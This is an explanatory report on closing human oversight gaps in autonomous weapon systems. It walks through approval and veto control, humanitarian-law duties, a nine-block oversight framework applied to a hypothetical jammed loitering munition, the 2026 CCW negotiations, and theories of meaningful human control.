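# Options for closing oversight gaps in autonomous weapon systems

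## What autonomous weapons are and what overseeing them means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The definition is based on what the weapon does, so it covers truck-mounted guns as well as aircraft, and weapons that run on 1980s electronics as well as those that use artificial intelligence (AI). The US Department of Defense's policy directive on these weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses nearly the same wording. So do the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, and the campaign group Human Rights Watch, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). Some critics think the definition is too broad. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler,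 Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that, read literally, it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

The user of an autonomous weapon does not know its specific target, or exactly when and where it will strike. Unlike a gunner, who chooses a place and time when firing a shell, the user chooses a description of a target, and something in the surroundings that fits the description triggers the attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) calls this uncertainty a core problem with the whole class. Writing the description in advance does not make the weapon any less autonomous. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) states this explicitly in a draft definition, which government experts wrote under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss rules for autonomous weapons.

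A remotely piloted weapon differs from an autonomous one because a person, though far away, steers it and decides on each attack. The distinction is not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) recounts how Ukraine struck Russian airfields in June 2025 with small drones whose operators picked the final targets on their screens, but each drone could also correct its course and explode on impact after losing the radio signal.

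Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition, because a person still has to order the attack. The Maven Smart System, which the US military is adopting, connects sensor feeds to decision-makers but does not fire weapons. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a commentary by the lawyer Elliot Winter, discusses Maven alongside weapons that do fire. The two are worth considering together because a recommendation can shape a lethal decision.

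### Weapons in use by 2026

The Bullfrog is a machine gun on a robotic mount that detects and tracks drones and aims at them automatically. The US Marine Corps selected it in July 2026 for a vehicle-mounted air defence system that relies heavily on electronic warfare, and the Army and Navy already use it, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). The maker, Allen Control Systems, gives a range of nearly half a mile and a cost per kill as low as $10. Price is much of the attraction, since Iran's Shahed drones can cost around $35,000 each and some of the missiles American forces use to stop them cost about $4 million. The published description covers detecting, tracking and aiming, but leaves open whether a marine must consent to each burst of fire, which is the first thing to ask when judging human control over the gun.

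A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Israel's Harpy has targeted radar transmitters this way since around 1990, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard it as fairly predictable because its tracking functions are simple. Russia's V2U is newer and harder to judge. Just Security reports that Russia deployed it in February 2025, that Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and that it can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming has cut the radio link. Ukraine is a party to the war, so its account deserves some caution. Outsiders have struggled to verify such claims before. Some analysts concluded that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked autonomously in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes this.

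### One attack, from the aim to the damage

Suppose a commander wants helicopters to cross a valley at night and needs the enemy's air-defence radars there disabled. The staff have a loitering munition that finds and attacks radars. Armed forces divide the work differently, but the attack would run roughly as follows.

1. The commander settles the aim: no working enemy radar in the valley between midnight and four. A person can still drop the aim here, or meet it by sending the helicopters another way.
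2. The staff study which radars stand in the valley, who owns them and who lives nearby. Legal advisers comment, and the commander picks a weapon or rejects it as unsuited to the place.
3. The staff set the limits: the signals that count as a target, the edges of the search area and the hour at which the munition must give up.
4. An operator activates and launches the munition on the commander's order. If the weapon runs without any later human check, nobody can affect the strike after this point.
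5. The munition circles while its software compares incoming signals with the target description. Given a working radio link, an operator can watch it, redirect it or call it back.
6. The software settles on one transmitter. Depending on the weapon and its settings, a person must now consent, or has a short time to refuse, or plays no part.
7. The munition dives and explodes. This is one engagement, meaning one use of force by the weapon against one target. With some designs an operator can break off the dive until shortly before impact.
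8. The staff assess the damage. Did the radar go silent, was it the right one, and was anyone else hurt? They can order another strike, withdraw the weapon from use or report a wrongful engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that the commander was not entitled, or did not intend, to attack. The munition has destroyed itself, so any data it did not transmit has probably gone with it.

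Most debate about autonomous weapons concerns steps 5 to 7. The earlier steps matter at least as much when the machine works faster than a person can follow. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggests that people may have to make some of the critical decisions earlier, during design, testing and purchase, and when deciding whether to deploy.

Moving a decision earlier creates a problem, though, because conditions can change between the decision and the strike. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The American directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If the swarm attacks unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved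 the original target would be held responsible.

### Approval, veto or neither

Under approval control, the weapon cannot attack until a person consents to that engagement. Under veto control, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it in time. Much of the literature calls the first "human in the loop", the second "human on the loop", and the absence of both "human out of the loop".

If the person does nothing, perhaps because they are distracted or the enemy has jammed the link, the attack goes ahead under veto control but not under approval control. Veto control therefore appeals to people defending a ship or a base against many incoming missiles at once, when a missed approval could be fatal, but it is a weaker safeguard for anyone the weapon has mistaken for a target.

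The US Department of Defense's categories match these two only roughly. Its "operator-supervised" weapons correspond to veto control, because people can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Its "semi-autonomous" weapons come close to approval control, but the operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. The category also includes some missiles that find their target only after launch. An operator can therefore satisfy the definition without consenting to each engagement. A 2026 White House memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may have changed.

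By the definition at the start, a weapon under veto control is still autonomous, while a weapon under working approval control is not, at least for that mission. The mission matters because the same weapon can often run under either kind of control. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on each attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also note that a loitering munition may shift between human-authorized and machine-executed attacks as the mission changes. A demonstration of approval control on a test range is therefore weak evidence of how a unit will use the weapon at the front.

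Diplomats and the Pentagon handle this flexibility differently. The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what its users *intend* it to do. The chair of the CCW expert group told delegates on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, that a system's capabilities matter, whatever purpose its designers had. On that reading, a drone that can attack alone may count as autonomous even if its owner always requires human consent. For someone checking oversight, the capability test is the safer starting point, since an owner can quickly change a procedure.

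Having a person in place does not ensure real oversight either, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers call this automation bias.

### The legal rules that every control has to serve

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, places duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks. Three of its rules are relevant to every choice about how to control an autonomous weapon.

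*Distinction* requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or civilian objects. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that was a lawful target while it carried soldiers but stopped being one when it returned to civilian use before the strike. Fighters who are wounded or surrendering are also protected.

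*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the direct military advantage. An enemy radar next to a crowded clinic is still a military target, but destroying it for a small advantage would probably break this rule.

*Precautions in attack* require people to take constant care to spare civilians. This includes verifying targets, choosing methods that do less harm and calling off an attack when the facts change. For example, a commander who learns that a market opens in the valley at six should make sure the munition stops searching well before then.

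Judging whether an attack is lawful is harder with an autonomous weapon because the user must do it before the weapon selects its target. A pilot can look at a bus before striking it, but a commander who activates a munition at midnight has to judge what it might meet at three. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the user needs reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and the means to limit them as international humanitarian law requires. The difficulty also depends heavily on the kind of target. Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature and tend to stay so, whereas a bus is a target only because of its use at the time. People are harder still to judge, and the ICRC finds it difficult to picture realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against them would not carry a significant risk of violations.

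None of the three rules plainly requires a person to look at each target. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar quoted in the JURIST commentary, finds no rule of IHL that necessarily excludes some reliance on machines, though Winter says this is not the prevailing opinion. Both sides could accept that the people involved must be able to meet their duties, but they disagree about how much human involvement that takes.

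### Control, oversight, responsibility and accountability

Writers on autonomous weapons often use these four words interchangeably. Suppose the munition in the valley dives on a weather radar at a civilian airfield.

*Control* is the power to affect what the weapon does. The staff had some control when they drew the search area, and an operator with a working link had some more. A *control mechanism* is any device, procedure or institution that people use to direct, limit, stop or check the weapon.

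*Oversight* is supervision of the weapon and its users by people or bodies that can demand an explanation and correct the problems they find. An inspector who can obtain the mission records and ground the munition has oversight, even if they take no part in the attack. An oversight gap is a point in the weapon's use that has no working control mechanism. A nine-block map that sorts controls by who or what exercises them and when helps locate these gaps.

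*Responsibility* is a duty that exists before anything goes wrong. A commander is responsible for an order, and a state for its armed forces. *Accountability* means that they are made to explain what happened and bear the consequences, whether discipline, prosecution or compensation.

One of these can be present without the others. An operator may have been able to stop the dive, but if nobody kept a record, no inquiry can establish why it went ahead. A commander may have to answer for a strike that nobody could have stopped. Boutin explains why such cases are hard to handle under criminal law. A war crime normally requires intent or awareness, and an operator with little real control over the weapon may have had neither. A commander who failed to set proper limits, or who knowingly activated an unpredictable weapon, is a more plausible defendant. The programmer worked far from the battlefield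 and long before the attack, and Boutin thinks that prosecuting programmers for anything short of deliberate wrongdoing would amount to scapegoating. The state has its own responsibility alongside that of any individual. Governments do agree that accountability cannot pass to machines, and Boulanin and colleagues report that government experts affirmed this in 2019.

### Who chooses the controls

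Treaty negotiators could set the outer limits for all states. In September 2026, the CCW group agreed by consensus on elements for a possible instrument, including human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, as its chair explained in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. The conference in November did not give a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). For now, most decisions are made within individual states.

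Legislatures pass laws, approve funding and can question ministers and generals about how forces use the weapons. Defence ministries write the standing policy and name the officials who must approve a weapon before development and before use. Acquisition programmes apply that policy when buying equipment. They decide whether a contract requires an abort link, a mission recorder or a screen that shows the operator why the software picked a target, and they can test for these features before paying. They also choose the type of contract. Janes reports that Allen Control Systems won the Marine Corps work through an Other Transaction Authority, which is exempt from many of the usual American procurement rules. Suppliers can also object to how their products are used. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon partly over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous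 weapons.

Commanders make the final decisions about whether to use the weapon, where and for how long, and whether a person must approve its attacks, can veto them, or has neither role. They can choose only from the capabilities that the programme bought. For example, if a munition's makers built it without an abort link, a commander cannot add one by giving an order.

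## Finding where oversight is missing

A missing abort link results from an earlier design choice or contract, so the search for oversight gaps has to extend well beyond the moment of attack. In *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen, Santoni De Sio and Dignum (2020) offer a method for this search, the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework. They object that most writing on human control considers one operator and one machine, and leaves out the institutions that choose the weapons and hold people to account.

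The framework is a grid. The rows are the three layers at which a control can work: governance (the institutions), socio-technical (the people using the weapon) and technical (the machine). The columns are the phases before, during and after deployment. An assessor writes into each of the nine blocks whatever control exists there. An empty block, or one whose control would not work, marks a possible gap.

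### The nine blocks

The paper tests the grid on controls that the Dutch armed forces already apply to conventional weapons. Each block below gives the general function, then the Dutch instrument.

| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | 1. Supervision in advance: mission mandate | 2. Oversight during use: targeting process | 3. Review afterwards: post-mission review |
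| Socio-technical | 4. Control measures set in advance: rules of engagement | 5. Ongoing control: forward air controller | 6. Accounting for the weapon's use: after-action report |
| Technical | 7. Input: weapon control status | 8. Feedback: in-flight feedback, as in guided missiles | 9. Output: battle damage assessment |

Before a mission, the United Nations or NATO issues a mandate, a political document that lists the tasks but contains nothing specific about using weapons. The rules of engagement, which define when troops may use force, must stay within the mandate. They in turn limit the choice of weapon control status, which determines how tightly a unit restricts a weapon's fire.

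During the mission, staff follow a targeting process that starts with the commander's aims and continues through the choice of targets and weapons, the attack and its assessment. A forward air controller directs individual air strikes and can keep tighter or looser control over the release of a weapon. Oversight in Block 8 was already limited before weapons became autonomous. Crews can control some guided missiles during launch, but most weapons are "fire-and-forget" and have no feedback loop after launch.

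After an attack, a battle damage assessment establishes whether it had the intended effect and what else it hit. The unit files an after-action report each time it uses a weapon, and the military police pass the report to the public prosecutor. When the mission ends, the government evaluates it for parliament and publishes the result, including how often troops used their weapons. The government sometimes orders another review five years later but is not required to.

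### Why two blocks come up short

Verdiesen and colleagues filled in the grid three times. Using only the academic literature on control, they could fill every block except block 2, because they found no process that lets an institution supervise a weapon while it is in use. Dutch military practice had an instrument for all nine blocks. When they replaced the conventional weapon with an autonomous one, oversight was lacking in blocks 2 and 5.

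Block 5 fails because these weapons have *executive autonomy*, a term from earlier research on software agents meaning that the machine chooses the means but not the goal. For example, an operator enters a destination and a drone works out the route. People likewise set an autonomous weapon's goal by giving it a target description, a search area and a time limit, but the weapon chooses which object to attack and when. In a conventional air strike, a forward air controller can refuse to release a bomb over a particular building, but nobody can do that once the weapon makes those choices alone.

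The strength of this result depends on the weapon. The paper uses a Dutch definition under which nobody can stop a fully autonomous attack after launch, so for such weapons the gap in block 5 nearly follows from the definition. A weapon under veto control does have an operator in block 5, but the paper leaves open whether that operator can keep up with a fast and complex machine well enough to step in. An assessor who finds a veto button should therefore mark block 5 as unproven until trials with real operators settle the question.

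The targeting process is careful but only partly fills block 2. *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis based on eleven interviews and three policy documents, reports that Dutch personnel described the process as robust for legal compliance. But the military runs it, and no independent body monitors it. Military courts may try soldiers who break the law, but only afterwards. Autonomy weakens the process further because, as Schipper points out, once the machine chooses targets, supervision during the flight is limited to what commanders authorised beforehand.

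Strictly, the complaint about independence also applies to ordinary artillery. Verdiesen and colleagues accept the targeting process as an entry in block 2 for conventional weapons but ask for an independent monitor when the weapon is autonomous, so they hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard. This seems defensible, because with a conventional weapon a forward air controller can at least testify to what happened. If block 5 is also empty for an autonomous weapon, there may be no witness, leaving a later inquiry with nothing to compare the official account against.

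### From missing controls to missing explanations

Verdiesen and colleagues, following the scholar Mark Bovens, treat accountability as a relationship between a person and a forum, such as a parliament or a court, that can question and judge that person. They identify a way autonomous weapons could break this relationship at each layer.

- A *technical accountability gap* exists if nobody can retrieve information about what the machine did and why.
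- A *socio-technical accountability gap* exists if an expert could interpret the machine's behaviour but its operators lack the skill or knowledge. They may also have little motivation to try, if nobody is going to ask them.
- A *governance accountability gap* exists if the people involved could explain themselves but no institution makes them do it. Junior staff suffer from this as well, because they lose protection against blame for decisions that others took higher up.

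The paper links the shortfall in block 2 to the governance accountability gap. Without independent monitoring during the attack, a forum cannot confirm that the conduct people describe to it took place.

The paper's link between block 5 and the socio-technical accountability gap is weaker. Being unable to influence a weapon is a different problem from being unable to understand it, and training can fix only the second. An operator might know exactly why a munition is diving on the wrong radar but have no way to stop it. An assessor should check for each problem separately.

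The technical accountability gap would show up mainly in block 9, where the weapon's records should be. It doesn't correspond to either of the two blocks.

### A munition that loses its link

Suppose the munition searching for radars in the valley is under veto control. It reports each transmitter it selects to the operator and dives 20 seconds later unless the operator refuses. At half past one, jamming cuts the radio link. The munition is still on its factory setting, which is to continue without the link. Twenty minutes later, it destroys the weather radar at the civilian airfield. This example is invented, but Russia's V2U can reportedly attack without a link.

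Going through the grid block by block gives this picture.

1. The mandate permits the operation but does not deal with lost links. If officials approved the munition on the understanding that an operator could always refuse, it is now doing something they never approved.
2. The targeting staff approved a search for radars before midnight. Since half past one they have known no more than the operator, and no outside body was watching in the first place. This block is empty.
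3. Parliament or a prosecutor can investigate, but only with the evidence that blocks 6 and 9 supply.
4. The staff set a search area and a time limit. They did not decide what the munition should do if the link failed, so this block has a hole in it.
5. The operator still has a screen and a refuse button, but neither works. This block is empty just when somebody needs it.
6. The operator can report when the link failed and where the munition was at the time, but cannot explain the dive.
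7. The munition carries the target description and the limits on board, so jamming does not affect them. The description was too broad, however, since a weather radar also fitted it.
8. The munition keeps comparing signals with the description and its own position with the boundary. This holds it to the goal it received at launch, which is no help if the goal was wrong or if the commander has since cancelled the operation.
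9. Other sensors show a wrecked radar at an airfield. The munition's own record of why it chose that radar has gone, apart from anything it transmitted before the jamming began.

The test for each block is whether its control would still have changed the outcome, or left usable evidence, with the link down. By that test, blocks 2 and 5 are empty, as expected from the general analysis, and blocks 4, 7 and 9 are weak. The test is better than a quick inspection, which would have passed blocks 4, 5 and 7 because each contains something.

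The easiest fix is probably to instruct the munition to stop attacking whenever the link fails, a rule that would be decided in block 4 and loaded in block 7. Approval control would have had the same effect, since the munition could not have received approval without the link. Under either option, an enemy could stop the attack by jamming the link, so a commander who badly needs those radars destroyed may resist the change.

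An autonomous weapon can log far more than a soldier remembers, but the log may not survive. Some of the people Schipper interviewed had noticed this weakness in block 9 themselves and suggested sending an observation drone to record the strike. That would help only if the drone returned or could transmit through the same jamming.

### How one repair leads to others

Verdiesen and colleagues propose three initial options for closing the two gaps. An institution could monitor the weapon during deployment, which would fill block 2. People could be given a mechanism to control the weapon's specific actions, which would fill block 5. Or engineers could build a technical mechanism into block 8 to control the system's goal. Policymakers and engineers often suggest this last option as a substitute for the missing human control in block 5.

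The earlier paper does not choose among these options. Verdiesen's doctoral dissertation, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), later pursued monitoring with the Glass Box method, which checks a system's visible inputs and outputs against rules that people set beforehand. The dissertation includes a simulation of these checks but assumes that nobody can contact the weapon in flight, so the simulated checks take place before take-off and after the flight. Verdiesen still lists a governance instrument for block 2 as crucial future work.

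Most of the controls now under discussion fit naturally into the grid. A person who approves or can stop each attack belongs in block 5. Limits set before launch belong in blocks 4 and 7, and the software that enforces them during the mission belongs in block 8. Independent monitoring would fill block 2, while records of use begin in block 9 and supply blocks 6 and 3. Legal reviews, senior approval and purchase conditions belong in block 1, but they can affect blocks much lower in the grid. For instance, a contract that requires a mission recorder largely determines whether block 9 will contain any data.

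A change in one block tends to require changes in others, because each depends on its neighbours for information and authority. For example, the damage assessment informs the after-action report, which should inform the post-mission review. A weakness in one block also affects the blocks that depend on it. If nobody monitors the weapon in block 2, control in block 5 is unsupervised, nobody can confirm the account in block 6, and the review in block 3 has to rely on that unconfirmed account.

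The paper therefore predicts that a new control during deployment will need changes before and after it. For example, if block 5 is changed so that an operator must consent to each attack, block 4 will need training and clear instructions. The operator will also need a display that shows what the software has found, and the system will need a log of who consented to what. If the programme pays only for the operator's console, it may gain very little control.

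Verdiesen's dissertation uses an invented case to show how a correction moves through the grid. An armed drone protects soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives. It may attack people if facial recognition identifies them as members of an opposing group with 99% confidence. It attacks three people behind a rock, and the after-action review finds that two of the matches were at 100% and one was at 97%. An audit then discovers that the software applied the threshold to the group's average, which was exactly 99%, instead of to each person. The error is discovered in block 6, but a requirement in block 7 caused it. Verdiesen proposes that the manufacturer correct the requirement and that the modified drone pass a new weapons review before it flies again.

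Dutch forces can change their own rules of engagement after a bad report, but the lessons of a post-mission review often fail to reach the next mandate. This may be because the Netherlands conducts the review while the United Nations or NATO writes the mandate. Verdiesen and colleagues recommend using these reviews when writing later mandates, although they concede that it is hard to fit one country's findings into a multinational document.

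### How far to trust the grid

The evidence behind the framework is thin and mostly Dutch. Verdiesen improved the framework with comments from academic, military and industry experts, but acknowledges that nobody has validated it with a structured method. The dissertation applies it to a single case, an armed aircraft in a tactical setting, and planning at higher levels of command might raise other problems. Schipper's interviews come closest to an outside test, but they cover one army where autonomous weapons were not yet fully operational, so much of what people described was what they expected to happen. An assessor in another country should keep the nine blocks and replace the Dutch instruments with local ones. Where after-action reports never leave the army, for example, block 6 is weaker than in the Netherlands.

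Schipper confirmed the gaps in blocks 2 and 5 and found a serious weakness in block 7. Staff can load a rule such as "attack only above 95% confidence", but the interviewees questioned how well that number reflects the real risk of hitting the wrong target. Software that performs well in one environment may fail in another, and there is no accepted way to compare a score of 0.95 with the quality of a human identification. Legal reviewers in block 1 and the people who train operators in block 4 depend on the software behaving as specified. A block can therefore contain a control that looks precise but has little effect. Schipper concludes that the framework helps diagnose problems but does not prescribe solutions.

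Political will is harder to assess with the grid. The Dutch version works partly because parliament receives the reviews and prosecutors receive the reports. A government that wanted no scrutiny could fill all nine blocks on paper by naming its own defence ministry as supervisor, monitor and judge. For blocks 1 to 3, an assessor should also ask who could force the ministry to answer, and whether they have ever done so.

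States also disagree about whether control is the right thing to measure. The United States argues that focusing on it would obscure the real challenges, according to *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), a commentary from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. Objecting to the concept is far from refusing oversight, but a state that holds this view may not regard an empty block 5 as a fault.

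The philosopher Wood (2026) might not regard an empty block 5 as a gap either, arguing that limits set before launch can keep a weapon under control, and its user responsible, even if nobody can intervene later. If that is right, block 5 can be empty as long as blocks 4, 7 and 8 are effective. The lost-link case shows how hard this condition is to meet, because the munition stayed within every limit and still hit a weather radar. Wood also assumes that states act in good faith, whereas independent monitoring in block 2 is most valuable when outsiders cannot be sure of that. The argument seems strongest for a weapon that attacks only warships on an empty stretch of sea, and much weaker for one that circles over a town.

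## Setting the requirements and criteria

A ministry that has found an empty block in the grid should decide what would count as filling it before any supplier demonstrates a product. Otherwise the requirement tends to describe whatever is on sale, such as "the munition needs an operator console". A better requirement would be "an operator must be able to stop a wrong dive within 20 seconds, and the munition must not start a dive while the link is down". Engineers can choose how to meet it, and a trial can show that an option fails it.

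The law and governments' commitments to each other determine part of the content of such a requirement. The ministry has to choose the rest, so it helps to know what is already settled.

### What states agreed in September 2026

The most recent international benchmark is the final report of the CCW expert group (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3; UNODA, 2026). The group adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report contains a "set of elements" that a future instrument might use, but it is not itself a treaty.

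The elements begin by characterizing the weapons. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the wording, which covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with lethal results without a human operator intervening. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated" combination. The chair thought the change made no real difference, but Aurel Sari, who wrote the EJIL: Talk! analysis, doubts this. In a network of sensors and launchers, one drone may spot the target, a server may confirm it and a different drone may attack, and these roles may change from hour to hour. Under the new wording, it may be impossible to list in advance what belongs to the weapon. A ministry can avoid much of this problem by naming, in its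 own requirements, every sensor, link and program that can influence an attack.

The chair also explained on record how to read "specific group of targets", a phrase that excludes some attacks from the characterization. According to the United Nations transcript, it means a group that the people planning the attack have selected themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a class of targets from which the machine chooses. The munition in the valley was looking for any transmitter that fitted a description, so the characterization covers it. The answer would be less clear if the staff had given it three radars they had already located, because the chair also insisted that capability is decisive, and the munition could still have chosen from the whole class.

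The chair told a later meeting that the elements include a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and some specification of how people exercise them. The word order may matter because "human" covers both nouns in "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the phrase several delegations had wanted in earlier rounds. Both the chair and Türkiye described the September text as referring to "control and human judgment", which a government could read as allowing control by preset software limits as long as a person supplied the judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) instead interprets the text as affirming that the law requires both human control and human judgement.

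The remaining elements cover prohibitions and regulations under IHL, legal reviews, measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and responsibility and accountability. The risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The chair softened this requirement one day before adoption. The United Nations transcript of 3 September, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the explanation that nobody can easily *ensure* understanding, so the text would only require that it be possible.

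Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the loss of references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the final version. Some of these terms had been disputed for years. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026), the legal scholar Rain Liivoja notes that the experts repeatedly considered requiring weapons to be "adequately predictable" but never agreed on it, and that national policies on military AI mostly avoid the term too.

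These properties still matter, but because of the deletions a ministry can't take a definition from the Geneva text and has to write its own. The deletion of "design and development" probably matters most in practice, because the faults in the lost-link case came from a factory setting and a broad target description, both of which existed before launch.

Türkiye stated for the record that the elements create no new obligations, that each "must" only reflects duties a state already has, and that control does not mean constant direct human control at every phase of use. It added that the text does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorized beforehand. A post listed by the Lieber Institute argues that the report does little more than restate existing IHL, which seems roughly right as a matter of law. The elements are still useful as a floor for requirements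 because Russia, China, the United States and their critics all accepted them, and a ministry that falls below that floor would be expected to explain why.

### Two more years of talks

The CCW's Review Conference was to take the next step in November. In October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol. A group of seven countries wanted to finish a year sooner. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject on 29 October.

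With the United States and Russia opposed to a treaty mandate, the conference agreed to a weaker outcome early on 21 November. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), countries now have two years to suggest rules that could be legally binding or optional.

No binding international standard on human control is likely before late 2028, and there may be none even then. Weapons bought in 2026 will still be in service at that point, so it would be prudent for their requirements to leave room for stricter rules. For example, a buyer could pay for an abort link and a recorder that current policy does not strictly require. Adding them later would probably cost more.

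### Why governments disagree about human control

Governments in the talks disagree about whether existing law is enough and whether "human control" is the right thing to demand. A government's position on the first question does not determine its position on the second.

Russia told the conference's preparatory meeting that it sees no convincing argument for further restrictions on weapons that use AI, that IHL fully applies to them, and that they can significantly reduce harm, according to the United Nations transcript. It accepts that human control is an important element of compliance, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control, which would let each government judge its own compliance.

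The United States objects to the term "human control". Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it explained in a 2018 paper to the CCW group that no single level suits every weapon and setting. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the American delegation rejected the term in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Its reasons were that existing IHL does not require fixed standards of control and that such standards could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities.

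The argument for the American wording has some merit. Nobody controls a fire-and-forget missile after launch, and armed forces have used such missiles lawfully for decades. Requiring a human operator might also do little good if the operator had no time to act. But "appropriate" and "good faith" are hard to test. A commander can act in good faith while looking at a screen that shows nothing useful, so anyone who adopts the American wording still needs a separate, more concrete document that specifies what the commander must know and be able to do.

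China speaks in favour of human control but applies it to a narrow class of weapons. A 2022 Chinese working paper described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any point in their operation, nobody can terminate them, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve through learning beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five, almost nothing qualifies as unacceptable. A munition that an operator can recall, for example, does not. China accepts other weapons as long as people can suspend them at any time. This condition is strict, because a munition with a jammed link would fail it. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* concludes that the approach leaves ample room for interpretation, and that China's lack of transparency makes it hard to tell whether existing rules restrain its development of such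 weapons. China supported a new mandate in September, provided that every state could accept it.

The ICRC wants binding rules that go further than the elements. ICRC (2026) recommends a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and a rule that the rest may target only objects that are military by nature. Both respond to the difficulty of judging an attack before the weapon has selected its target. Since 2021, the ICRC has also argued on ethical grounds that life-and-death decisions should not pass to sensors and software. A ministry that rejects the ban can still adopt the second rule as a default and require a written justification for each exception.

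By early September, 76 states supported moving to treaty negotiations, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW, more than half of its membership. Midway through the November conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, gave a higher figure, although supporting a binding instrument may not be quite the same as supporting the opening of negotiations. Austria, one of the most active of these states, argued in September that countries need legal clarity, that a patchwork of national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion without a negotiating aim would resolve nothing. But the CCW decides by consensus, so no majority can overrule one determined objector.

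None of these positions tells a ministry whether a particular console is good enough. Two pieces of academic work get closer.

### When a person's control is real

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for such control. They adapted these conditions from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it came from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own.

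The *tracking* condition requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. If a fact would give those people a reason not to attack, the system's behaviour should change when that fact is present. The munition in the valley fails this condition. Its users had an excellent reason to spare a civilian weather radar, but the munition responded only to the signal, which was the same whether or not the radar was civilian.

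The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who could understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. When the munition dived on the weather radar, the operator understood it but could not affect it. The staff had never decided what it should do without a link. An engineer at the manufacturer had chosen the factory setting, perhaps years earlier, without knowing about the valley. Tracing therefore fails too, unless the ministry had made someone sign for that setting.

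Neither condition requires a person to watch the attack, so they are compatible with Wood's view that limits set before launch can be enough. An operator who approves everything on the screen could still fail both. This makes the account attractive to people on both sides of the dispute over "control". Its weakness is that "relevant moral reasons" can be read in many ways. The commander, the operator and the villagers under the flight path have different reasons, and the conditions don't settle whose should prevail, which makes them more useful for diagnosing a failure than for writing a contract.

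*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) treats the purpose of human oversight as reducing risk, and argues that oversight works only if the person doing it has four things.

- *Causal power* is enough influence over the system and its effects to change what happens.
- *Epistemic access* is a suitable grasp of the relevant parts of the situation.
- *Self-control* is the ability to decide and then act on the decision, which exhaustion or panic can take away.
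- *Fitting intentions* means that the person actually wants to do the job, which is to reduce the risk.

They argue that the first three together amount to moral responsibility for the outcome. The fourth is separate because a responsible person can still have bad aims, or just different ones. An operator whose unit rewards a high number of strikes, for example, may recognise that a target is doubtful, have time to refuse it, and still let the strike go ahead.

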